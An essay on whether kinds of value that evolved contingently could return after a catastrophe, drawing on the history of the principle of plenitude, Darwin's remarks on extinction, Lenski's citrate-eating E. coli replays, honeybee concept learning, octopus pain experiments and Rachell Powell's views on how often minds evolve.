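# The contingency of evolved values and whether lost kinds of value can be recovered

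## The argument that lost kinds of value do not come back

Many things that people value have a biological history. Friendship exists because some animals came to live in groups whose members could tell one another apart. Music depends on hearing, memory and a liking for pattern. If an octopus's life can go well or badly, that is because one line of molluscs evolved large brains. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much of this had to happen. An outcome is contingent if it depended on particular earlier events, so that a small change in them would have produced a different outcome. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the idea famous by imagining a rerun of the history of life with a different result. The opposite pattern is convergence, in which separate lineages or cultures independently arrive at similar outcomes, as birds and bats did with wings. If a catastrophe destroyed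 convergent goods, they might reappear after a long time, whereas contingent goods could be lost permanently.

An argument for guarding against such losses starts from that contrast. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some kinds of value depend on particular valuers or value-bearers. (A kind of value is a distinct way of being good, such as friendship, play or birdsong, as opposed to an amount of good. A valuer is a being that cares about things, whether or not what it cares about is good. A value-bearer is a being or thing that has worth, for instance because its life can go well or badly.)
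2. These valuers and value-bearers arose contingently.
3. Once they are gone, evolution will not produce them again and nobody will be able to rebuild them.
4. Nothing that takes their place will fully make up for them.
5. So there is reason to preserve them while they exist.

Whether something arose by chance is a separate question from whether its loss is permanent. A chance invention is easy to recover if someone wrote it down. Something that evolution would reliably produce again may still be gone for practical purposes if evolving it again would take longer than the Earth has left. The premise about replacements is more ethical than biological. Someone who thinks that only the total amount of well-being matters can accept every earlier premise and still be unpersuaded, provided that other creatures go on to live equally good lives.

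The conclusion is also a matter of degree. Let V be the worth of some kind of value, p the chance that it returns after a loss, and s the share of its worth that a replacement would make up if it did not return. The expected permanent loss is then V(1 − p)(1 − s). With an even chance of return and a replacement nine-tenths as good, the expected loss is a twentieth of V. This is still a reason for preservation, but a much weaker one than if all of V would be lost permanently. The formula assumes that one can measure a replacement and the original on a single scale, which a defender of the argument may well deny.

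Contingency also raises an objection to this argument. If evolution could have gone very many ways, then most possible kinds of value have never existed, and nobody grieves for them. Gould made this point when he imagined the human lineage dying out early: "Most possibilities are never realized, and who will ever know the difference?" A defender can reply that we already have the existing kinds, whereas nobody knows how to find the unrealised ones, and that existing value-bearers have something to lose. These are good reasons to protect what exists, but they do not show that keeping it is always better than making room for something new.

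### Three senses of "evolved values"

The phrase "evolved values" can refer to what creatures care about, to the worth of their lives, or to the moral codes of their cultures. The care of children shows how these three things differ.

Human parents love their own children, partly because their ancestors had few young, which were helpless and died without care. Sea turtles bury their eggs and leave. Suppose an intelligent species had evolved from animals with the turtle's habits and felt no special attachment to its own offspring. Its members might still live lives as good as human ones, with other pleasures and other loves. They might also adopt the rule that nobody may leave a hungry child unfed, because without it too few children would survive to sustain their society. In that case, the accident of ancestry would have changed only what they care about.

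Worth can also vary on its own. Many philosophers hold that a life can go well or badly only for a being with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Philosophers dispute whether a lineage could protect its children as fiercely as humans do and punish neglect by law, yet lack sentience because of some early difference in the nervous system. If it could, then on this view its members would have human motives and a human code, but their lives could not go well or badly for them.

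Moral codes are the easiest to vary. People in two societies can love children equally and give them equally happy childhoods, even if one society holds the father responsible for a child and the other the mother's brother.

A finding about one of these senses therefore settles little about the others, and for moral codes, even how contingent they are is unknown. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, in *Predicting the Future of Mind*, doubts that rerunning scientific inquiry would give unrecognisable results each time, because truth-seeking and the needs of the human body constrain what people come to think. But he warns that anyone who expects people to converge on good values despite the accidents of history must be confident of having surveyed the alternatives, and there has been only one run of human history to survey.

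### Re-evolution, reconstruction and substitutes

Re-evolution is the return of a lost trait or kind through a new run of natural selection. Its likelihood depends on how much history the trait or kind needs and how much time is available. Moynihan, in *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs*, contrasts hydrogen atoms, which form without any long preparation and are common throughout the cosmos, with kangaroos, which need a long series of particular ancestors and so occur only where that series unfolded. Moynihan (2026), in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, reports that experts expect complex life on Earth to last another one to one and a half billion years, and he takes about four billion years to be the shortest path from unorganised matter to a complex mammal. If both figures are right, complex mammals would not have time to evolve again on a sterilised Earth. But the four-billion-year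 figure is the length of the only run we know of, so we don't know whether a faster one was possible. The figure also would not apply after a lesser disaster, because evolution would start from whatever had survived.

Reconstruction means deliberately rebuilding something lost from records, remains or relatives. It can be far quicker, but it needs someone able and willing to do it, so losing humanity could also prevent many other things from being reconstructed. It is also unclear what counts as success, because people can copy an old moral code and even obey it without feeling what its first adherents felt. Moynihan thinks attempts to revive past cultures produce inauthentic versions coloured by modern nostalgia.

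A substitute for something lost is a different thing that either fills the same role or is equally good, and a thing can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A new grazing animal might keep a meadow open exactly as the old one did but have a much poorer life, or it might live as richly as the old one while the meadow turns to scrub. Anyone who claims that a loss has a substitute has to say which sense they mean.

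### The principle of plenitude

For most of Western history, learned people would have denied that lost kinds stay lost. In 1936 the historian Arthur Lovejoy named the belief behind this denial the principle of plenitude. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan distinguishes three versions of the principle. In the weakest, whatever can happen will happen. In the second, it will happen again and again, and in the strongest, everything possible is already happening. The second version is enough to imply that every extinction is temporary.

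Aristotle gave the belief a logical basis. On Moynihan's reading, he thought that something is possible only if it happens at some time, and that the past is infinite. If a species could vanish for ever, it would therefore have done so already. The species still exist, so none of them can vanish for ever. Later thinkers rejected both assumptions. Around 1300, the theologian Duns Scotus defined something as contingent if its opposite could have been actual at the same moment, which allows for possibilities that never happen. The idea of an infinite past remained respectable until twentieth-century cosmologists found evidence that the universe had a beginning.

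In a fragment of 1715, Leibniz supposed that a book of 100 million letters could hold the public history of the Earth for one year. Because the number of such books is finite, he concluded that histories must repeat given enough time, so that the kings of his day would reign again and he himself would again be living in Hannover and writing the same letters to the same friends. With an alphabet of 24 letters there are at most 24 to the power of 100 million such books, a number about 138 million digits long. A world that lasted for more years than that would have to repeat the record of some year, but not of every year. It could pass through a condition once and then enter another that it can never leave, which physicists call an absorbing state. Moynihan gives the extinction of a species as an example. The universe is also far too young for this argument to guarantee any repetition yet, since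 its age in years, about 14 billion, is a number of eleven digits.

Plenitude often came with a claim about goodness, though many pagan authors who believed that species return made no such claim. The medieval philosopher Nicholas of Autrecourt started from the displeasure people feel when a thing ceases to exist, and reasoned that the universe must always contain the same quantity of good. In 1711, the Earl of Shaftesbury extended the idea to whole planetary systems, and held that their destruction served the good of the larger system. Around 1800, as Moynihan recounts in the interview, the theologian William Paley argued on similar grounds that mice and mosquitoes are useful because they fill the regions that people leave empty, and so keep the value in the world from dropping below a certain level. Paley was in effect proposing a substitute for people, though one that would limit the loss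 of value rather than fully compensate for it.

Naturalists had a mechanism for this principle. A theory at least as old as Augustine held that each species exists before its living members as invisible, indestructible seeds, which float in the air and grow into animals wherever conditions suit them. If animals can form this way, without ancestors, little is lost when the last member of a species dies. In the 1720s the French diplomat Benoît de Maillet granted that species had disappeared from many countries, but he thought they could reappear at any time because their seeds were still in the air. Georges Buffon, who also accepted the seeds, imagined in 1777 that every living individual died at once, and predicted that a new living nature would follow, with "the same varieties in the particular forms". As late as 1819 the German biologist Lorenz Oken wrote that the first human children had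 formed in sea slime, without parents.

Some naturalists still expected lost species to return even after the discovery of extinction. According to Moynihan's essay on the early earth sciences, Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley allowed between the 1660s and the 1710s that earthquakes or a comet could destroy species or even all life, but both expected humanity to reappear afterwards. By 1800 the fossil record had persuaded naturalists that some species had gone for good. Yet some decades later the geologist Charles Lyell wrote that the iguanodon might come back to the woods under the right conditions, and in the 1840s Louis Agassiz denied that the animals of one geological age descended from those of the age before. Naturalists had no agreed account of how species begin, so they could not judge what it would take for a lost species to return.

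Moynihan restricts this history to the Western tradition and concedes that the record of past thought is patchy. His claim that modern cosmology has all but ruled out other Earths with the same history is weaker, because a universe with a beginning could still be infinite in space. He grants that people can still look for the old consolation in multiverses and cyclical cosmologies, but copies that nobody could reach would not restore what the Earth had lost.

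### Darwin's two remarks

In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that the same form never reappears after its extinction because "the link of generations has been broken." He thought this would hold even if exactly the same conditions recurred and the offspring of another species adapted to fill the vacant place. The new occupants would still differ from the old ones, because they would almost certainly inherit different characters from their own ancestors, and organisms that already differ go on to vary in different ways.

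Darwin illustrated this with the fantail, a fancy breed of pigeon. If every fantail died, breeders might produce a new one from the surviving stock that was hard to tell from the old. If the parent rock-pigeon died as well, Darwin thought it incredible that anyone could raise an identical fantail from another species of pigeon, or even from another established domestic breed, because the new bird would almost certainly inherit some slight differences. So whether a loss can be recovered depends on which relatives survive. Darwin had already remarked in an 1837 notebook, which his son Francis quotes in the introduction to *The Foundations of the Origin of Species*, that a species which gives rise to others is "not utterly cut off". The dinosaurs are an example, since their descendants include the birds.

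Darwin's claim about the fantail concerns identical forms, and he expected a new form to differ only slightly from the lost one. A pigeon with a slightly different tail might please its breeder just as much and have just as good a life. His argument therefore counts strongly against the re-evolution of any kind of value that requires exactly the lost creatures, but much less strongly against the return of a kind that a range of creatures could support.

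Darwin considered a far larger loss in a letter to Charles Lyell dated 23 September 1860, the year after the *Origin*. He was discussing why new mammals had not developed on islands, which he attributed partly to lack of time but more to the absence of any living animal intermediate between mammals, reptiles and fish from which a new mammal could arise. He then imagined that every vertebrate in the world except the reptiles had been destroyed. Millions of ages might pass, he wrote, before reptiles could become as highly developed as mammals, and because of what they had inherited they would form "some quite new Class & not Mammals,—though possibly more intellectual!!"

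Darwin hedged this letter with "might", "could" and "possibly", and ended by calling it speculative, though Moynihan cites it as evidence that he thought the return of rational beings inevitable. The *Origin* supports Moynihan's reading better, because Darwin expected there that natural selection would carry bodily and mental endowments towards perfection. That expectation has become less accepted since the 1980s, when evidence that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs suggested that even a thriving lineage can die out through bad luck, and that nothing like humanity would necessarily have evolved if the asteroid had missed.

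The two remarks are compatible. The reasoning in the *Origin* implies that mammals would never return, while Darwin speculated in the letter that something at least as clever might eventually replace them. If mammals were valuable only for their intelligence, the reptiles' descendants could restore all of that value, given enough time. But any part of their value that lay in being the particular animals they were, with their own attachments and ways of enjoying life, would still be missing, however intelligent the new class became. Darwin did not say how much that part was worth.

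## What bacteria that evolved to eat citrate show about rerunning evolution

Darwin reasoned from pigeons and imagined catastrophes because he could not restart evolution from an earlier point. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the 500-million-year-old animals of the Burgess Shale in Canada, Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything that had happened since, and letting it run again. He doubted that a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again, and regretted that "we can't possibly perform the experiment."

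The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould had described two different experiments under one name. In one, the tape restarts from exactly the same conditions, so any difference in the outcome comes from chance events along the way. In the other, a small detail differs at the start. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) treats these as two aspects of contingency, since in both the outcome depends on a history that did not have to happen. The second experiment is closer to recovery after a catastrophe, because the survivors would not be in the state from which the lost kind of value first evolved.

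Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who helped re-examine the Burgess Shale fossils, reached the opposite conclusion to Gould's. He argued in 2003 that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." On this view, physics and the environment allow only a few good solutions to each problem, and natural selection reaches them from many starting points. His evidence is convergence, and Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, extends the case to microbes with the example of bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms that independently evolved a rotating tail driven by a molecular motor. He also regarded bacteria as the best approximation to a rerun of evolution, because they breed fast and survive freezing.

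### Twelve populations and one exception

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moved a hundredth of each population into fresh medium, where the cells divided six or seven times before the glucose ran out. Every 500 generations the laboratory froze samples that it could later revive.

The twelve populations changed alike in most respects, roughly as a follower of Conway Morris would have expected. All of them evolved larger cells and faster growth, and many of the same genes mutated in several populations, though rarely at the same position in the gene.

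The medium also contained a great deal of citrate. *E. coli* can live on citrate without oxygen, but in air it cannot bring citrate into the cell, so a large supply of food went unused. In the first 30,000 generations, each population produced billions of mutations, far more than the number of possible single-letter changes in a genome of 4.6 million letters, yet no population evolved to use the citrate in air. Shortly after generation 33,000, one flask turned unusually cloudy because bacteria that could use the citrate had multiplied.

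In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) traced the citrate users back to the frozen sample from generation 31,500, where they made up about 0.5% of the population. Their share rose to 19% by generation 32,500 and then fell to about 1%, probably because other cells had become better at competing for glucose. The citrate users then evolved to use citrate better, which let them take over, and the population grew several-fold. The other eleven populations still could not use citrate when oxygen was present after 65,000 generations.

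### Replays from the freezer

One possible explanation was that the ability to eat citrate came from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. The other was that the decisive mutation worked only in cells that already carried certain earlier ones. If the first explanation is right, a replay should have the same chance of producing citrate-eating bacteria whichever frozen sample it starts from, whereas if the second is right, replays from later samples should produce them more often.

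Blount and colleagues ran three sets of replays. In the first, they returned revived bacteria to the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread far more cells on plates where citrate was the only food supplied and waited for weeks.

| Replay experiment | Replays | Successes | Generation of the successful founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) |
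| Citrate plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 |
| Citrate plates, more cells, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) |

Across the three experiments, 17 of 3,212 replays produced citrate users, all starting from cells of generation 20,000 or later. None of the 852 replays from earlier cells succeeded. The largest experiment would not have been convincing alone, since chance would produce a pattern at least that strong about 8% of the time. For the three experiments combined, that probability is below one in 10,000.

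Even the later founders evolved the trait in fewer than 1% of replays, so the earlier mutations had made it more likely but still rare. The result also quantifies Darwin's point about the fantail pigeon, that recovery depends on which relatives survive. If every citrate user had died, the trait would have been much more likely to evolve again from surviving bacteria of generation 32,000 than from those of generation 10,000.

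### Potentiation, actualisation and refinement

Lenski's group divides the trait's history into three stages. Potentiation is the build-up of changes that bring the trait within reach without producing it. Actualisation is the mutation that first produces it, and refinement is the later mutations that make it work well.

Actualisation happened when a cell duplicated a stretch of DNA containing the gene *citT*, which codes for a transporter that *E. coli* normally makes only without oxygen. The new copy landed next to a promoter (a sequence that switches on the neighbouring gene) that was active when oxygen was present. The cell could now take in citrate, but only by exporting succinate, another useful compound, in exchange. Refinement included a mutation that switched on a second transporter, DctA, which brings the succinate back into the cell.

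Potentiation was harder to explain. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the ability to use citrate would have been slightly beneficial even in the original ancestor. But mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were then sweeping through the population, and a weak citrate user could not have competed. Those mutations then made the ability harmful. Later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and by then large improvements had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough for further mutations to improve their use of citrate.

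Some of the later mutations seem to have been adaptations to acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, describe the trait as contingent on an earlier relationship in which some cells fed on acetate released by others. The trait's history therefore included interactions with other cells in the flask as well as changes in the cells' own DNA.

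Epistasis occurs when the effect of one mutation depends on another. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without epistasis, a mutation would have the same effect on fitness whatever had come before. Earlier mutations would then not influence which later ones succeeded, and there would be no meaningful contingency of this kind.

### The objection from direct selection

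Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that citrate use took fifteen years to evolve in Lenski's experiment because of his routine. They grew *E. coli* either with citrate as the only food or with a little glucose or glycerol as well, and in the second case they transferred the cells weekly instead of daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. The generation count understates the time, because the cells spent most of each week without dividing, but the quickest case still took only 19 days.

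They explain the difference by what happens between transfers. Extra copies of *citT*, the early step, arise often but reduce the cell's fitness and are easily lost. In Lenski's flasks, fresh glucose arrived every day, before cells with extra copies could gain much from the citrate, so selection removed them. Lenski's strain also lacks five letters of a gene it needs to switch on DctA, so it required an additional mutation. With citrate at the concentration Lenski used, the trait appeared within nine weeks in 15 of 16 flasks of another strain, K-12, but in only 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's strain, and there only in its weak form.

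Minnich and Hovde (2025) restate the objection in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They put the combined chance of the necessary mutations at about one in 10^14. Lenski's laboratory had grown roughly 10^14 cells by generation 33,000, so they conclude that the delay can be explained without a special history. They think the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have acquired the trait quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. They accept that Gould may be right about other cases.

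In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues answer that the new mutants appeared only under prolonged, intense and focused selection. The 2008 replays support a stronger reply. Within each set, every founder faced the same conditions, but only the later ones produced citrate users. A rare event equally likely at any time would not explain that pattern. On the plates, citrate was the only food supplied, yet the original ancestor still produced no citrate users. The five missing letters in the founding strain are themselves an accident of history, of the kind Gould had in mind. The objection does show that the chance of evolving the trait depends heavily on the environment, so "one population in twelve" applies to Lenski's flasks and not to *E. coli* in general.

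These experiments are closer to reconstruction than to re-evolution. Van Hofwegen and colleagues knew which trait they wanted and arranged conditions that favoured it, and it evolved in weeks rather than the fifteen years it had taken without help. A lost trait that is unlikely to re-evolve may therefore still be recoverable if someone intervenes. But the intervention worked only while the necessary parts survived. A strain without *citT* never produced a citrate user.

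### Anole lizards and the missing failures

Similar natural experiments have also occurred in the wild. *Replaying the tape of life*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that anole lizards in the Caribbean separately evolved legs and tails of lengths suited to particular habitats. The case is impressive because whole sets of species evolved similarly on several islands. Natural selection is a plausible cause, since lizards evolved shorter limbs when biologists confined them to narrow perches in field experiments.

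But the anoles all inherited much the same body and genes from a common ancestor, so they are much better evidence about what anoles will do on another island than about what an unrelated animal would do there. Blount and colleagues found that the clearest trend in the wild is for populations of one species, and closely related species, to evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do. Their survey of 51 laboratory studies on 17 species tentatively supports this.

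The laboratory studies also show that overall performance repeats more reliably than the traits and genes behind it. In one of them, Lenski's group took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. At first some grew much better than others, but within 1,000 generations they had become about equally fit. Unrelated animals can likewise do the same job by different means. A woodpecker extracts grubs from wood with its beak and long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its teeth and a long thin finger. Either could substitute for the other in that role, though their lives are presumably very different.

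Lists of convergent species cannot settle how repeatable evolution is, because they leave out the cases where convergence did not happen. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and did not evolve them. Blount and colleagues list counterexamples that evolved only once, including elephants, chameleons, octopuses and hominins, the group to which humans belong. An animal whose body evolved only once may still have traits that evolved more often, and minds may be one of them.

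### The statistics of reruns

Suppose that each rerun independently has a chance p of producing some outcome. The chance that at least one of N reruns produces it is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 100, 300 reruns give about a 95% chance of at least one success. An outcome that is unlikely on any one planet can therefore be almost certain to occur on at least one of many. For a loss on Earth, N is the number of separate opportunities for recovery that the surviving lineages and the remaining time provide. The chance of return in the earlier formula for expected loss is 1 − (1 − p)^N, not p.

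If N trials in a row fail, we can be 95% confident that p, the probability of success in each trial, is below about 3/N. This is because the probability of N failures, (1 − p)^N, is close to e^(−pN), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Blount and colleagues used this reasoning when they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells. Dividing 3 by 8.4 trillion gives an upper limit of 3.6 × 10^−13 mutations to citrate use per cell per generation, about a thousandth of the usual rate for a single-letter change in DNA. The approximation fails for small N, and after a single failed run p could still be as high as 95%.

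One success in twelve populations is weak evidence too. The best estimate of p is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 38%. Even if p is exactly 8%, a scientist who repeated Lenski's whole experiment would see no citrate users about a third of the time, and might reasonably report that *E. coli* cannot evolve the trait.

The count also depends on how one describes the outcome. All twelve populations evolved faster growth, one evolved citrate use, and no two accumulated the same set of mutations. Evolution looks more repeatable when its results are described in less detail. Choosing the description before seeing the results helps, but that is difficult with a trait that attracted attention because it was surprising.

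Human evolution poses a further problem because, if intelligent life had failed to evolve on Earth, nobody would have been here to record the failure. Lenski, by contrast, could have recorded twelve unchanged flasks. Suppose that observers evolve on half of all suitable planets, or on one in a billion, and that there are enough planets for some observers to exist in either case. Every observer will then find that observers evolved on their own planet. Because both hypotheses make this finding certain, it does not favour either, and the same is true of any step without which there could have been no observers. We can therefore learn little about p from a single history that contains its own observers.

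Some philosophers reject this conclusion because they hold that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, which would favour the larger p. But their argument rests on how people should reason about being observers, and Earth's history is still a sample of one. The octopus's large brain is more useful evidence, because humans could presumably have existed without it. The dates of the necessary steps may also be evidence of how hard they were.

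### What reruns cannot show about values

Replay experiments, which count cloudy flasks, help us estimate the chance of return but not the other two quantities in the formula for expected loss.

Biologists also can't decide how specifically to describe a kind of value when judging whether it has returned. Many lineages might be able to restore friendship if its good is that animals care about particular companions, but far fewer could if it also includes human conversation and jokes. If it requires these exact people with this exact history, it resembles the exact sets of mutations that never repeated. An experiment could in principle measure how often each of these versions recurs, but deciding which is worth having back would require an ethical argument.

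Experimenters find convergence most reliably in fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. Two lineages can become equally fit even if one has a much better life than the other, or if only one has any experiences at all. Selection doesn't tend to restore a good thing that doesn't affect reproduction. Bacteria also lack culture and reflection, so we can't infer from Lenski's experiment whether a society that had lost a moral code would recover it through argument.

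Even recognising that a lost kind of value had been recovered would be harder. A standard test plate turns from green to blue when a colony on it feeds on citrate, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a new creature or a revived custom has the worth of the one it replaced.

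## How often minds have evolved, from octopuses to bees

If only sentient beings can have lives that go well or badly, a catastrophe that wiped out sentience would end all such lives for good unless sentience evolved again. Biologists can't count the origins of sentience directly, as Lenski's laboratory counted the flasks that turned cloudy, but they can estimate how often brains have evolved and test whether animals with brains act as though they feel anything.

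### Three lineages with brains

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Rachell Powell asks whether minds are a historical accident or an outcome evolution tends to repeat. On Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape (2026), she said there is strong evidence that several groups of animals independently evolved brains and active bodies, which can pursue, handle or flee from things. Arthropods, which include insects and crabs, were the first. Some were already fierce hunters in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when vertebrates probably did not yet have heads. Vertebrates followed, and then cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

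The family tree is one reason to think these origins were separate. The last common ancestor of the three groups probably looked like a small worm, and many of its other descendants, such as clams, have only a few clusters of nerve cells. An octopus's nervous system is also laid out very differently from a vertebrate's, and its arms do much of their own sensing and control of movement.

The case for independent evolution is weaker for the earliest steps. Insects and vertebrates use related genes to lay out the brain in the embryo, so some biologists think their common ancestor already had a simple brain. Powell regards the difference between a cluster of nerve cells and a brain as a matter of degree. If the common ancestor did have a simple brain, large brains evolved three times from a shared beginning, much as bacteria that already carried the earlier mutations repeatedly evolved citrate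 use in replays.

Powell points out that people could have existed to ask about minds even if bees and octopuses had none, so the evidence from these other minds avoids observer selection bias. The three origins may not be fully independent, though, because one lineage's mind may have helped bring about another's. Powell thinks the early arthropod hunters set off arms races among other animals, and biologists commonly attribute the octopus's large brain partly to competition with fish.

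Zoologists sort animals into about thirty phyla, or main body plans, and only three of these contain lineages that evolved large brains. Suppose each phylum therefore has a one-in-ten chance of evolving them. If a catastrophe destroyed those three phyla and ten others survived, the chance that at least one of the ten would evolve a large brain is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This estimate is probably too high. Gould thought that the early steps of an embryo's development become very hard to change once later steps depend on them, which would make today's starfish less adaptable than their Cambrian ancestors. But large brains would need to evolve again only if the catastrophe had killed every insect, every fish and every octopus.

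### Bees that match what they have just seen

Giurfa, Zhang and Jenett (2001), in *The concepts of ‘sameness’ and ‘difference’ in an insect*, tested whether honeybees can learn a relation between two things. Each bee entered a Y-shaped maze past a sample, such as a coloured disc. It then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and the other with a different one. Only the matching arm led to sugar solution, and the experimenters randomly varied which arm matched. Another group trained with vertical or horizontal black-and-white gratings.

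To test whether the bees had learned a general rule or just a separate habit for each of the two colours, the experimenters gave bees trained on colours a choice of gratings they had never met in the maze. The bees picked the matching grating. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* reports that they also transferred the rule from one sense to another. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, a 2021 review, reports that honeybees also learned the reverse task, in which the experimenters rewarded them for choosing whichever stimulus differed from the sample.

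Honeybees can even match patterns by number. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees that had seen three blue dots chose a pattern of three yellow lemons over one with a different number of lemons.

Bumblebees did worse in a related task. In *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees*, ten bees learned to choose the object that matched a picture. Eight of them then had one trial each with new objects, and only two chose the match. Eight trials are few, but if the bees had followed a general rule 70% of the time, they would do this badly only about 1% of the time. They may have done worse because matching an object to its picture is harder than matching two colours.

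The honeybees' success is good evidence that they can learn an abstract relation, but poor evidence that they feel anything. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (2018) presents a computer model of parts of the bee's brain that learns both sameness and difference. In principle, an animal could solve the task by responding more weakly to whatever it has just encountered and learning whether a weak or a strong response leads to sugar. A bee with no conscious experience might do that as well as a sentient one.

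### Octopuses and pain

Tests for pain bear more directly on whether a life can go badly. All animals can detect damage and recoil from it, which biologists call nociception. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience. An animal can recoil by reflex without such an experience, so experimenters look for lasting changes in an injured animal's behavior.

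Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* describes how Robyn Crook of San Francisco State University used a test common in research on rats and mice. She let pygmy octopuses explore two chambers, one with spotted walls and one with striped walls, and noted which each animal preferred. The next day she sedated the octopuses outside the chambers and injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each. After they recovered from the sedation, she confined each octopus for 20 minutes in the chamber it had preferred.

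Some hours later, the eight octopuses injected with acid avoided that chamber. Seven others injected with harmless saline showed no clear change. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the groups less than 1% of the time. Because the injection had happened elsewhere, the octopuses seem to have associated the chamber with how they felt while they were in it.

In a second experiment, Crook injected acid or saline before confining each octopus in its preferred chamber. She then injected the local anaesthetic lidocaine at the same spot and confined the octopus in the other chamber. The octopuses given acid came to prefer the second chamber, but those given saline did not, so the drug was not attractive in itself. Every octopus given acid without anaesthetic groomed the spot with its beak throughout the 20 minutes and stripped off a small patch of skin. In tissue from other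 octopuses, injecting acid into an arm caused more than half an hour of activity in the nerves leading to the brain, and lidocaine stopped it.

In a 2020 preprint, Crook called octopuses the first invertebrates shown to experience pain. The published paper more cautiously describes behaviour "indicative of affective pain experience". *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) cites Schnell and colleagues' criticism that the second experiment had no group given acid and then saline instead of lidocaine. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the octopuses preferred the second chamber because their pain had stopped there or because it was not the first chamber. The first experiment does not have this weakness.

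*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) argues against the view that octopuses feel pain, using older studies in which researchers removed parts of the brain. Octopuses without one region, the inferior frontal system, still swam away from harmful stimuli and still learned from electric shocks in visual tasks. If they felt pain, several regions would each have to generate it separately, which the paper considers unlikely given the known circuits of those regions. This is a reason for doubt, but separate generation may be less strange in an animal whose arms do so much on their own. Also, a response that survives surgery doesn't show that an intact octopus feels nothing.

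Better experiments are possible. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* uses a list of signs from Sneddon and colleagues that together would make a good case for pain. One is that an injured animal gives itself a painkiller or spends energy to get one. Crook's experiment could not show this because she decided when her octopuses received lidocaine.

### What Powell expects to recur

Powell thinks there is good evidence that bees, much like humans, perceive a unified scene in which objects have places and properties. An active animal has to tell food from predators and obstacles, so she infers that this way of perceiving may be close to a law of evolution. She says science cannot yet explain why any of it should feel like something. But if experience results from perceiving this way, experience has evolved several times too.

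She does not expect whole animals to recur. She calls it the "bundling fallacy" to assume that the traits of a species on Earth would appear together elsewhere. Her example is the film *Arrival*, in which the intelligent aliens have bodies like octopuses and squid. Evolution might repeatedly produce animals that perceive a unified scene without producing that body again.

Powell also insists on sorting repetitions by their causes before counting them against Gould. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs share a shape that reduces drag, which any fast swimmer has to overcome. Caribbean anoles resemble each other largely because they share ancestry, which Gould could easily accept. Brains are a mixed case. Active animals face similar problems everywhere, but arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods probably all inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor. Their minds are therefore weaker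 evidence about life on other planets than about recovery on Earth, where many of the surviving animals would have nerve cells too.

Powell doubts that humans are cleverer than dolphins, and attributes human technology instead to cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves the inventions of earlier ones. Yet she says people lacked a robust form of it for about 99% of their history, even though they already had language, morality and close cooperation. In her view, dozens of separate adaptations had to come together, and humanity could easily have died out before they did. She mentions an effective population of about 2,000 around the time of the Toba eruption, some 70,000 to 75,000 years ago, and a global population of about 20,000 for tens of thousands of years afterwards.

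The long delay is only limited evidence for Powell's view. Researchers dispute how much harm Toba did, and culture may have accumulated slowly because populations were small or the climate was unstable. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so some large cultural changes were repeatable once people had reached a certain point. But those farmers all belonged to one species, which makes them more like the anoles than like bees and octopuses. Stronger evidence for Powell's view is that dolphins, crows and octopuses are all clever, yet none has developed a culture like the human one. If she is right, goods that depend on that kind of culture, such as symphonies and scientific theories, would be much harder to recover than the capacity for enjoyment.

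According to a published review of her book, she ignores contrary evidence and other plausible approaches at several key points, offers at best a weak account of how minds could possibly have evolved, and treats humans as the measure of all things. The criticism is fair if she is claiming that minds like ours are common in the universe, because three related lineages on one planet can't establish how common they are. It is less persuasive against the narrower claim that complex brains evolved more than once on Earth, which anatomical evidence supports. Her interest in bees also makes the charge of human-centredness seem odd, though she does single out cumulative culture as unique to humans. In the 2026 interview, she called the dispute between contingency and convergence unresolved.

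### Soares on intelligence without experience

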